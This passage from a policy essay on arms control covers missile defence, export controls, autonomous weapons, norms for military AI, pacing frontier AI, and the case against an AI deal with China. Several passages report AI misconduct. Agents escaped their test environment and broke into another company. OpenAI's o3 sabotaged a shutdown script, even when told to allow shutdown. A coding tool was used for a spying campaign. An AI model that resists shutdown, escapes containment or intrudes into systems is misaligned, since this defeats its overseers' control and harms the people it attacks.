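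The proposal would not apply to China, though, and it would leave out many weapons. Ground-launched gliders with ranges below 5,500 kilometres would not count. Non-nuclear gliders on ships and attack submarines would fall under a political commitment to transparency, because neither country has allowed inspections of those vessels. The rules would keep Russia's air-launched Kinzhal missiles off its Tu-22M bombers, but Russia could put any number of them on short-range fighters.

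Brooks would accept, at minimum, a narrower rule that counts only nuclear-armed, silo-launched gliders with intercontinental range. Russia would probably object, since it also fears American conventional strikes on its nuclear forces. The broader rule seems better because it counts gliders whatever their payload. But any cap would mainly limit how many gliders could arrive in a surprise attack, without making them slower or their targets easier to predict.

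### Exchanging missile defence plans

Russia fears that the United States could destroy most Russian missiles in a first strike and then shoot down the few launched in reply. Vladimir Putin has demanded binding limits on missile defences before any further talks on nuclear cuts. Brooks thought no plausible Senate would approve such limits.

He would get around this by having the two countries share their plans. Under a legally binding agreement, each would tell the other how many interceptors it intended to deploy over the next ten years, and where. They would update these plans every year and promise not to change them without, say, three years' notice.

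This would help a Russian planner decide how many warheads Russia needs. In 2020 the United States had 44 interceptors defending its territory and planned to have 64. Without an agreement, the planner might worry that there could soon be several hundred. Under an agreement, the planner would know that any expansion beyond 64 was at least three years away, so Russia could wait before building more warheads in response.

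Brooks acknowledges that the United States would give up little, because Congress takes so long to approve and fund new programmes that three years' notice would not really constrain American plans. He is also unsure about verification, saying only that the other side could "perhaps" check the declarations. But he thinks such an agreement could still help both sides accept a wider treaty. In 1991, when Moscow wanted limits on nuclear cruise missiles at sea, each side declared that it would deploy no more than 880. The United States could not have deployed that many, as the Soviets almost certainly knew, but the declarations allowed both sides to move on from the issue.

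Vaddi and Acton would leave missile defence out of a new nuclear treaty, because adding it could make the whole negotiation collapse. They prefer informal steps to show that American interceptors in Europe are too slow to catch Russia's long-range missiles. Péczeli suggests inviting Russian observers to bring their own measuring equipment to a test. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* describes a more ambitious trade, in which the United States would offer China talks on limiting interceptors in return for limits on missiles with ranges above 500 kilometres.

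Russia has reason to want more than a promise, which the next American president could drop. But a president can also withdraw from a legally binding treaty, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 so that the United States could build a national missile defence.

### Updating export control lists

Missile treaties do little to control technology that people can send by email. *How Emerging Technology Is Breaking Arms Control* (Nelson, 2022) is about export controls, which are supposed to stop countries and armed groups from acquiring what they need to make weapons. New products now appear faster than officials can add them to the lists of controlled goods. Design files for 3D printers, including files for nuclear centrifuge parts, can also cross borders without passing through customs.

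Governments have repaired these controls before. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, supplier countries created the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control exports that the existing rules had missed. In the early 1990s they updated its list because Iran had been using unregulated technology in its nuclear programme. Nelson wants governments to act before a problem like this appears. Her main proposals are:

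- updating control lists more quickly
- starting from the threat, such as someone making centrifuge parts, instead of from a particular machine
- "cross-regime harmonization", meaning that the different export control groups tell each other about new threats that could affect them all
- involving companies continuously, since they develop much of the technology

Company involvement matters because a badly worded rule can do harm. In 2013, members of the Wassenaar Arrangement tried to control software for breaking into computer networks, and security companies objected that the wording would also restrict the tools they used to defend networks.

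Nelson thinks the agreements depend on each other, so one group's failure to control a technology can weaken the efforts of the rest. She also admits that attempts to modernise the lists have had little success so far. These groups rest on political commitments, which is awkward for anyone who wants binding rules everywhere. They can change their lists quickly partly because no parliament has to ratify the changes.

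### Binding rules for autonomous weapons

Many governments want a binding protocol on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort in 2026. Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of civil society groups, counts 98 states that support a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), supporters argue that the existing laws of war were not designed for machines that choose targets. The United States prefers voluntary norms, while Russia says that existing law already covers the weapons.

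The seven countries asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). A Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair one of the conference's committees proposed 15 days in each of the next two years instead. In November the conference agreed to draft a text by 2028 but left open whether it will be binding.

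The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that people could lose control over decisions to use force if states wait to act. Its *Autonomous weapons* (2026), issued during the conference, urged states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots complained that the compromise would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues argue that these countries should stop waiting for consensus. Using a database at Uppsala University in Sweden, they sorted 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how much oversight each provides. In the strongest group, an independent body can check what states report. In others, states only report on themselves or can raise concerns with each other. Nearly 40% of the agreements have no oversight. States made 17 new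 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

Wan and colleagues worry that rules on military AI will go the way of the Biological Weapons Convention, with states reporting voluntarily and nobody checking. Their alternative is a treaty among willing states, modelled on the talks that produced the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. Those talks, known as the Oslo Process, differed from talks under the consensus rule in four ways:

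- Countries had to commit to a shared goal before they could negotiate.
- They set a two-year deadline.
- They could take votes, so no country had a veto.
- Civil society groups took part alongside governments.

According to Wan and colleagues, 111 states signed the treaty banning cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China did not sign it, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. Wan and colleagues say the treaty has nevertheless made using these weapons more damaging to a country's reputation.

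The Oslo model solves the veto problem but does less about the lack of checks that Wan and colleagues found. The Convention on Cluster Munitions relies on states' own reports and has no standing inspectorate. A treaty on autonomous weapons closely modeled on it would bind its members but give them little ability to detect cheating. It would also leave out the countries building the most advanced systems, at least at first. The case for such a treaty therefore rests on the hope that its standard will spread to countries that have not signed.

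A weaker agreement may be a useful first step. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* found that less restrictive agreements came before all six of the major treaties it examined. A 1980 protocol regulated landmines without banning them, and many people considered it a failure, but campaigners kept going until they won a ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997. This suggests that voluntary rules need not rule out binding ones later.

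### Limiting AI without counting it

The main objection to extending treaties is that the method used for nuclear weapons depends on counting them, and nobody can usefully count AI models. Supporters of binding rules can reply that a treaty could instead limit what developers need to build AI, or ban particular uses of it.

Persi Paoli and colleagues, writing for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, doubt that governments could enforce export controls on algorithms. They suggest controlling AI chips, the equipment used to make them or the cloud computing services that run on them. Like New START's limits on launchers, these controls would restrict something physical, though whether inspectors could check limits on computing is a separate question.

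Banning a particular use of a technology does not require counting weapons either. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research group, wants to prohibit weapons in which AI selects and attacks human targets. In 1995, states banned blinding lasers on humanitarian grounds before anyone had used them in war. The Chemical Weapons Convention also shows that a treaty can regulate dual-use technology according to its purpose. It bans toxic chemicals as weapons but allows industry to use many of the same chemicals for peaceful ends.

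A ban on autonomous weapons could miss some of the most dangerous uses of AI. Wan and colleagues describe a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 that killed 168 people, according to Iranian authorities. They cite an investigation that found an American AI system had probably relied on old data that still listed the school as a military compound. The system supplied intelligence to people who ordered the strike, so a rule about weapons that attack without human intervention might not have applied. Legal reviews of AI advice tools, which Persi Paoli and colleagues propose, would address this problem more directly. But they think a single new treaty on military AI is unlikely soon, and that softer measures have a better chance in the short term.

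## The case for shaping how states develop and use new technologies

Jenkins largely agrees with supporters of extension about nuclear weapons. She calls verifiable, binding treaties "excellent tools" for managing nuclear risk, and when she wrote in 2023 the State Department was still trying to bring Russia back into New START. Her doubt is whether the same tools can do much about AI. The argument has three steps:

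1. AI is general-purpose and spreads quickly through ordinary commerce, so a military application may leave no distinctive trace for an inspector to find.
2. Some of the danger comes from carelessness. A state might deploy a system that is badly designed or poorly tested, or give it to people who do not understand its limits.
3. Governments therefore need new measures that promote responsible development and use, alongside the older ones that manage arms races.

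The point about carelessness matters most because a promise to be careful depends less on inspection. A government may gain from secretly building extra warheads, so its rival needs inspectors. But deploying an untested targeting system endangers a government's own soldiers and could draw it into a war it did not want, so it has reasons to test the system even if nobody is checking. Those reasons do not cover every danger, however. If an AI system lets commanders strike faster but leads to more mistakes, a government may well accept the mistakes.

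Jenkins wants the new measures to supplement treaties and does not rule out new treaties later. She describes arms control as a slow, experimental process in which rivals talk until they find common interests, and formal agreements come at the end. She also wants new technologies to make agreements easier to verify. The State Department was sponsoring research on quantum sensing for future on-site inspections. Quantum sensing uses quantum effects to make very sensitive measurements. Jenkins was counting on a nuclear treaty for the new measures to supplement, but New START has since expired.

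### How a promise is supposed to change what armies do

Shaping relies on a chain of events:

1. One government restrains itself in public and explains its policy.
2. Other governments make the same promise.
3. The UN General Assembly votes for it, so that it becomes an expectation about every state.
4. Armed forces write it into their training, testing and procurement.

The United States had this sequence in mind when it pledged in 2022 not to test missiles that destroy satellites, and when it launched a Political Declaration on military AI in 2023.

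If a government promises that every AI system that suggests targets will pass a test with deliberately misleading data before its troops use it, its allies have a practical reason to do the same, because they may have to fight alongside those troops. Companies that sell to several armies would also rather meet one standard than several. A General Assembly resolution would not be binding, but it would give governments an agreed text to cite when they criticise a country that skips the test, and the vote would show which countries opposed it.

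The final step makes the promise last. Once the test is in a contract, the supplier has to design a system that can pass it. Officers who train with tested systems come to expect them. A new defence minister could drop the promise quickly, but would need much longer to change how an army trains and buys equipment.

This process can fail at its first step or its last. A government gives up little by making a first promise if it was not going to do the forbidden thing anyway. It could also vote for the rule at the UN and then ignore it, because outsiders can see a vote much more easily than they can see a training course. Jenkins proposes transparency, including exchanges of information between governments. Rivals could then compare what they are told with what they observe, although they would still depend on each other's honesty.

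### Shaping use and shaping development

Shaping use means influencing what armies do with a technology. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Either country can follow that principle without limiting the AI it builds. According to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026), experts from both countries proposed building on the principle in September 2026. One danger is that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave either government only minutes to judge what the other had done.

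Shaping development means influencing what gets built and who can have it. Companies make many of these decisions. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in software. Leading AI companies had already promised, in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments linked to a summit in Seoul, to reduce the risk of their models contributing to chemical, biological or nuclear harm. TIME suggests that both real concern and fear of legal liability probably motivated the companies.

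Governments can also use the law to control how their companies release new technologies. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. So even if a promise between governments is non-binding, a government can use its legal power over its own companies to keep it.

Rules on use and decisions about development fail in different ways. A government can tighten or loosen its rules for using a system overnight, and in a crisis it might be tempted to loosen them. Decisions about development can be harder to reverse. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, no government can recall every copy. But because AI is general-purpose, it is difficult to hold back a dangerous military ability without also losing useful civilian ones. For example, a model uses the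 same skill to find flaws in an enemy's network as it does to find flaws that a hospital needs to fix.

Most of Jenkins's examples concern use. Several later proposals pay more attention to development, and therefore to companies.

### Using concern about AI to reduce nuclear risk

In 2026, Perry World House launched a project to let nuclear risk reduction "piggyback" on political interest in AI safety. Governments that refuse to negotiate over warheads may still be willing to discuss the use of AI around them. The project will look for measures that might be acceptable to China and to different political leaders in Washington and the other nuclear powers.

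The obvious place to start is an AI system that decides on its own to launch a nuclear weapon. Perry World House notes that governments have found this idea easy to disavow but have not yet formally committed to renouncing it. Since nobody seems to want such a system, a formal commitment would be easy to make, but it might also do little. Systems that advise people are harder to address, because a human could still make the final decision after an AI system had filtered all the evidence.

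Perry World House thinks people often overstate two obstacles to agreements on AI. The first is how quickly models change. New ones appear within months, but armed forces take years to absorb them, so an agreement reached now would still have time to influence how they do it. The second is the role of private companies. Because companies develop AI commercially, some of the standards and tests for it are already public, and governments could refer to them in an agreement. For example, two rivals could promise that any AI in their early-warning systems will pass a published reliability test, without describing the systems.

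The point about public tests is the more convincing of the two. Armed forces may be slow to adopt their first AI system, but after that they could replace its model with a stronger one while changing little else. An agreement that took several years to negotiate might then cover systems that behaved quite differently from the ones the negotiators had in mind.

### Bringing AI companies into arms control

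Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, want arms control to begin before armed forces adopt dangerous uses of AI. They define anticipatory arms control as seeking restraint before a technology arrives in forms that are already militarised or difficult to restrict. They also want AI companies involved, because decisions about whether and how to release a model can affect the risk from nuclear and biological weapons.

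The reason for including companies is that nobody has all the relevant knowledge. A company may notice that its new model answers difficult questions about a virus, but it probably cannot tell whether those answers remove a real obstacle to making a weapon. Judging that takes someone who knows how biological weapons programmes succeed and fail, and those experts may not hear about the model until it is public. Herzog and colleagues therefore call for a standing forum where developers and outside experts would decide together which abilities need closer scrutiny or limits. They think the industry, in which each company now decides for itself, has often stopped short of restricting models that make money.

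Shaw and colleagues think AI might be more useful to a technically advanced country stuck on the last few steps towards a nuclear weapon, or to a nuclear power that wants a better warhead, than to a terrorist. They worry less than many people about terrorists building a bomb with a chatbot's help, because terrorists would still need fissile material and precision manufacturing. In biology, they point to cloud laboratories, which let people run experiments remotely, so inspectors might not know where to look until dangerous work was well under way.

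Supporters of this approach have started to build a forum for it. In April 2026, more than 100 people met at Asilomar in California, where scientists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. The participants included staff from leading AI laboratories and US national laboratories, according to *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026), a report by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which convened the meeting. The organisers then published seven principles, including that humans must keep meaningful control over the use of nuclear weapons and that AI developers must help to anticipate risks.

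These principles are still far from working rules. The conference secretariat adopted them on the basis of the discussions, so they do not commit the companies or governments that took part (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026, *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*). A principle such as "AI must protect human survival" also does not specify which test a developer should run or which result should stop a release. Shaw and colleagues recognise the need for shared standards and thresholds. Several states and leading AI companies have endorsed continuing the process, and a second conference is due in April 2027.

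Shaw and colleagues, like Jenkins, want to strengthen existing treaties, but they doubt that the treaties can address AI quickly. At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators removed every mention of AI from the draft and still failed to agree on the text. Meanwhile, AI could help with inspections under existing rules. It could detect changes at sensitive sites in satellite images, and inspectors could use software replicas of facilities, called "digital twins", to prepare better questions before a visit.

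### Replacing nuclear weapons

New technologies might also make nuclear weapons less useful. Williams (2026), in *Disarmament by Replacement*, distinguishes disarmament, a deliberate process of reducing and relying less on a weapon, from obsolescence, when the weapon no longer has much strategic use. A weapon usually becomes obsolete because something else does its job better. She argues that states have often given up weapons they no longer needed, including zeppelins and offensive biological weapons, but almost never ones they still valued.

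Williams says a substitute for nuclear weapons might have to deter enemies, bring prestige or destroy hardened targets deep underground. She considers advanced conventional weapons, synthetic biological agents and some new capability that a "helpful" AI agent might develop as possible replacements. She warns that the replacements could be easier to use, less humane and increasingly outside human control, and that a world without nuclear weapons might not be better than the present one.

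She therefore proposes governing the possible successors before states depend on them. She would use the existing talks among the five recognised nuclear powers, known as the P5 process, and have the United States build closer relations with private companies.

The idea of replacement has faced opposition for years. In *The Substitution Fallacy*, Colby (2010) responded to an earlier suggestion that conventional weapons might replace nuclear ones. Governments also show little sign yet of losing interest in nuclear weapons. Perry World House notes that Emmanuel Macron announced a plan in March 2026 to enlarge France's arsenal. If Williams is right that states keep the weapons they value, disarmament through replacement is a distant prospect.

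A partial replacement could also make a crisis more dangerous. If the United States developed conventional missiles that could destroy deeply buried missile silos, it would have less need of nuclear weapons for that task. But Russia and China, fearing for their silos, might want more nuclear weapons or keep them ready to launch at shorter notice. This risk supports Williams's case for discussing the successors early, but it is also a reason to be careful about wanting them.

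### Pacing the development of AI

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies could be close to automating AI research, that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it, and that society may need the option to gain time. In the letter, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

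By that evening 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The total later passed 1,300. By one estimate, only about 10% of Anthropic's employees and 3% of OpenAI's signed, but the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies endorsed the letter.

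Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes why AI companies find it hard to slow down. Every company might prefer that they all slow down rather than all race, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to the rest. Each company therefore has a reason to keep going whatever the others do, and so does each country.

The letter does not call for a slowdown now, which helps explain why so many people could sign it. It also does not specify what the tools would be. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, one of the signatories, would start by making companies more open about the models they are training and using internally, then build ways for countries to coordinate that each can verify. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, thinks coordination between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China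 Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to take up the idea at their AI dialogue that September.

Pacing is an ambitious form of shaping because it concerns how fast the technology develops. It can also require the methods of a treaty, since a country that slowed its companies would want good evidence that its rival was doing the same, and a public promise might not be enough. Anthropic's proposal for a possible slowdown would need several leading laboratories in several countries to agree, and the Council on Foreign Relations treats it as a very complex kind of arms control.

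Some critics think the letter is too cautious. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the letter understates that danger. He also doubts that security measures or oversight could contain a self-improving AI. Thezvi agrees with much of this, but thinks fewer people would have signed a letter with plainer language.

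Some of the signatories soon became more direct. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". By then, OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped their test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. So a company can slow some of its work alone, at least after a serious accident, but that falls well short of a reliable way to pace the whole industry.

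### Is shaping a method?

Jenkins wants to move states towards a "more predictable and stable" international system. Critics can reasonably object that this is a goal, not a method, and that almost any government could endorse it while continuing to build whatever it wants.

Jenkins would reply that the method is to talk, publish policies and promote norms, and that negotiators find out what rivals can agree on by trying. The goal can also help negotiators choose between measures. *Arms Control*, a research project at King's College London, starts from crisis stability and arms-race stability rather than from any type of treaty. It then looks for trades between countries with different strengths. For instance, one country might accept limits on missile defence if the other promised not to interfere with its satellites.

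This is a fair answer about how to begin, but it doesn't explain how anyone would know that shaping had failed. If Russia had deployed 1,600 warheads under New START, it would have broken the treaty. It is much harder to tell when a country has departed from a responsible "trajectory". The proposals would be stronger if they included steps that others could check, such as a date by which each government would publish its rules for testing military AI.

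### Who does the shaping?

The other serious objection is that shaping may mostly benefit whoever is ahead. Jenkins quotes Biden's hope, expressed beside the British prime minister, that AI would develop in a way "fundamentally aligned with our value set". Officials in Beijing could easily read this as a plan for the United States and its allies to write the rules. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place.

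Companies raise a similar problem. UN Today complained that Anthropic chose who could use Mythos without a government mandate or international oversight. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) makes a related point about the company's advertisement for a policy manager on chemical weapons and explosives. The job is to stop an AI model from helping someone make such weapons, which is close to the purpose of some arms control treaties, but the company does not answer to the bodies that oversee those treaties.

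Supporters of shaping mostly accept that this is a danger and try to design their proposals to avoid it. Shaw and colleagues say that a process run by powerful Western states and their richest companies would lack legitimacy, and they want the people who would live under the rules to help write them. Perry World House is asking from the start what China could support. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that preparations for pacing avoid disadvantaging cautious countries and laboratories or concentrating power in a few companies.

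Binding treaties can favour powerful countries too. Most countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty even though it favours the five recognised nuclear powers, which suggests that an unequal agreement can last if the weaker parties also gain from it. China might accept American-drafted rules on testing military AI because it too would suffer from an accidental war. It would be much harder to get China to accept a limit on how fast it can catch up. Salib thinks the United States would have to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal, which is far more coercive than hoping that China will follow a good example.

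## The case that neither can restrain rivals

Some American strategists think the United States should not offer China a deal on AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject both treaties and softer international rules. Michaela Dodge is a researcher at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They put the chance that any treaty would really limit advanced AI work in authoritarian countries at "essentially zero".

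### The argument against a deal

Dodge and Hochberg call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons. Arms control depends on what they call "count-and-cap" logic, in which the parties agree on a number and inspectors check it. They see AI as an industrial capability, so countries compete over what they need to produce it, such as chips, chip factories, engineers and electricity. Like Jenkins, they note that one model can do civilian and military work without any change that an inspector could see. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that an AI model, Claude, wrote most of this part of their article.)

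They also expect China to cheat. An American company has to obey a treaty once it becomes domestic law, but the Chinese Communist Party could make sure Chinese companies ignored it. And because China is behind in leading models and the hardware to run them, it would gain from rules that slowed everyone else down.

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg think would let Beijing write the rules and would spread advanced technology to China and its allies. They cite the precedent of Atoms for Peace, the 1953 American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, which sometimes ended up helping countries build weapons. They also point out that a Chinese state-sponsored group used an Anthropic coding tool to carry out 80–90% of a spying campaign in 2025. The group went after about 30 targets and broke into roughly four.

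Dodge and Hochberg propose that the United States and its allies deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise while developing AI as fast as they can. They cite estimates that this advantage has a half-life of five to ten years.

### Technology and politics in the argument

The argument combines claims about technology with claims about politics, and they count against different kinds of agreement.

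| Premise | Concerns | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can usefully count AI models | Technology | Numerical limits on models |
| The same model has civilian and military uses | Technology | Bans on military models that leave civilian ones alone |
| China would cheat and the United States would not | Politics | Promises that nobody can check |
| Rules slow the leader | Politics, and who is ahead at the moment | Limits on how fast AI develops |
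| The two governments want incompatible world orders | Politics | Any agreement, if they disagree about everything |

Jenkins accepts both premises about technology and still wants agreements, so the premises cannot settle the question. They rule out a cap on models, but not a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches.

The policy of denial is also hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can inspect or cap the inputs to AI. Chips are physical objects, and if American officials can keep advanced ones out of China, a treaty might be able to limit them too. Dodge and Hochberg admit that current enforcement has gaps. Singapore has charged three men over an alleged scheme to disguise where servers containing restricted chips were going, and at least 11 Chinese entities have sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. These gaps would make a treaty harder to enforce,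 but they are a problem for export controls too.

The premise that rules slow the leader is weaker than it looks because it depends largely on the premise about cheating. If a rule slowed both countries equally, the gap between them would stay about the same, and a freeze at today's level would keep China behind. China gains on the United States only if the rule slows the United States more or if China breaks it.

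Some of Dodge and Hochberg's evidence even suggests that Beijing and Washington share an interest. In tests by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. It still got around the script in 7 of 100 runs when researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that controlling the spread of such technology is very important. But an AI system that resists its operators would be a problem for both governments, which gives them a reason to discuss it.

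### Gray's paradox

Dodge and Hochberg take their political premises from the strategist Colin Gray, who argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control must fail. Gray's paradox is that countries that might go to war need arms control because they are hostile, but the same hostility stops them from agreeing on anything important. Friendly countries could agree easily but have little reason to. Britain and France, for example, could each destroy the other's cities, and neither worries much about it.

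This argument does not fully explain the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union reached serious agreements long before their rivalry was nearly over. In 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, they set up a hotline and agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. In May 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, less than three weeks after the United States had mined North Vietnamese harbours that Soviet ships were using. When they signed the INF Treaty in 1987, Soviet troops were still fighting American-armed rebels in Afghanistan.

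Gray's supporters can explain some of this. A second agreement in 1972 froze the number of missile launchers but let both sides put more warheads on each missile, which they did for years. The INF Treaty and the deeper cuts that followed came when Mikhail Gorbachev was already winding down the rivalry, much as Gray would expect. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is harder to explain. It restricted a weapon that both countries were building at a time of hostility, and it lasted 30 years.

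Schelling and Halperin argued that hostility between rivals rarely extends to every issue, while Gray's paradox rests on the assumption that it does. The United States and China can want opposite things for Taiwan and still both want to avoid a war that starts because a computer misread a radar signal. Dodge and Hochberg say China will join an AI agreement only to the extent that it expects a comparative advantage. But preventing an accidental war would benefit both countries without giving either an advantage.

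The paradox still helps predict which agreements will be hard to reach. Rivals are most reluctant to give up a weapon when they think it could decide a war, and both governments suspect that AI could. Limits on AI itself will therefore probably be much harder to negotiate than limits on its use around nuclear weapons.

### Who cheated, and where

Dodge and Hochberg compare China with Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and with the Soviet Union. Versailles is an odd comparison, because the winners of the First World War imposed it on a defeated enemy. They also knew that Germany was breaking it and did nothing. That is a good reason to plan a response to violations in advance, but Versailles is weak evidence about a bargain that both sides chose.

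The Soviet record is a better comparison, and it weakens the case for arms control. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. It also built a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Later, according to the United States, Russia developed a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned.

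However, most of this cheating happened where nobody could look. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. Inspections under the INF Treaty had ended in 2001, and American officials think Russia started work on the missile in the mid-2000s. American satellites found the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983, while it was still being built, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. Under New START, the United States did not declare Russia in violation until January 2023, when it did so because Russia was refusing to admit inspectors.

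The American record is better, though not perfect. The United States missed its 2012 deadline for destroying its chemical weapons by 11 years (Russia missed it too, by less). When American governments disliked a treaty, they usually withdrew from it openly. So Dodge and Hochberg are right that the secret cheating was mostly on one side, and courts, Congress and the press plausibly make a breach harder to hide in the United States. That is a reason to check what China does rather than rely on its word, but it doesn't show that agreements with checks are useless.

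They add that treaties made it harder for the United States to learn about the weapons it had agreed to restrict, while a country that cheated kept learning. This is a fair worry about biological weapons, because a country that stops working on them loses expertise. New START had the opposite effect, because each side learned far more about the other's missiles than it would have without the treaty.

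The United States would also have an unusually strong way to punish a Chinese violation of an AI agreement, because it could cut off chips. The supplies that Dodge and Hochberg want to withhold instead of negotiating could help enforce a deal, but the threat weakens as the United States restricts more of those supplies in advance.

### What China wants

So far, China has refused numerical limits on its nuclear weapons. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Beijing has consistently rejected three-way reduction talks with the United States and Russia because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) puts China's arsenal at about 620 warheads and the other two at more than 5,000 each.

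Donald Trump has described China's bargaining position more bluntly. In the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), he recalls that the Chinese offered to stop their build-up and asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons in return. After such a cut, the United States would still have nearly five times as many warheads as China has now.

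China has traditionally insisted that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will engage in arms control with them. In November 2026 Xi Jinping repeated that the world should eventually destroy all nuclear weapons, but left out this condition. One omission is weak evidence of a change in policy. American and Chinese officials last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. In 2026 they have met quietly on the sidelines of other gatherings, but those meetings were about American allegations that China has resumed nuclear testing.

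China's argument is partly self-serving, and it weakens as China adds warheads. But a country with few weapons does have more to fear from inspectors, because each site they visit holds a larger share of its force.

The United States and China have swapped roles on AI. Xi urged safeguards at the White House in September 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). When he and Trump next met, in Shenzhen in November, Xi again called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports.

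Each government therefore prefers limits in the field where it would gain from them. The United States has far more warheads than China and wants China to stop building them, while China is behind in AI and wants rules that would apply to the leader. Dodge and Hochberg could reasonably say that neither wants restraint for its own sake. Still, each has something the other wants, so in principle they could trade, though it would be hard to work out how many warheads a rule on AI is worth.

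### What the three leaders agreed

On 19 November 2026 Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and issued a declaration with four short points. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), says that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The three leaders also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The other points concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court.

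The declaration sets no ceilings and no date for the dialogue to begin. According to Reuters, Putin acknowledged that its goals were not ambitious and said nobody would have to comply with it. The sentence about nuclear war dates from 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed it. The five recognised nuclear powers repeated it in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

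The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said that the meeting could be a starting point, but that there were no grounds to expect negotiations soon, let alone to discuss their format, according to Lenta.ru's *Ryabkov Assesses the Possibility of Continuing Nuclear Disarmament Talks* (2026). He meant both talks with the United States alone and talks that included China. Ryabkov had said much the same about American talks a month earlier, according to RIA Novosti's *Ryabkov* (2026), so the summit does not seem to have changed Russia's position much. Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov sounded a little more hopeful on 25 November. Life.ru's *Ushakov* (2026) reports that the three foreign ministries will keep working on the summit's topics and may return to nuclear risks.

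Ryabkov also thought it would be "rash" to treat security as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons are appearing, according to Kommersant's *Ryabkov* (2026). This view could help people who want to bring emerging technologies into arms control, but it could just as easily give Russia a reason to refuse nuclear limits until the United States agrees to discuss everything else.

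It is unclear whether the three leaders discussed AI together. *APEC Summit LIVE* (Mithun MK and Fathima Zahra H, 2026) listed it among the expected topics, but the declaration does not mention it. The subjects that the Arms Control Association lists from the Chinese account of the meeting and Putin's press conference do not include it either.

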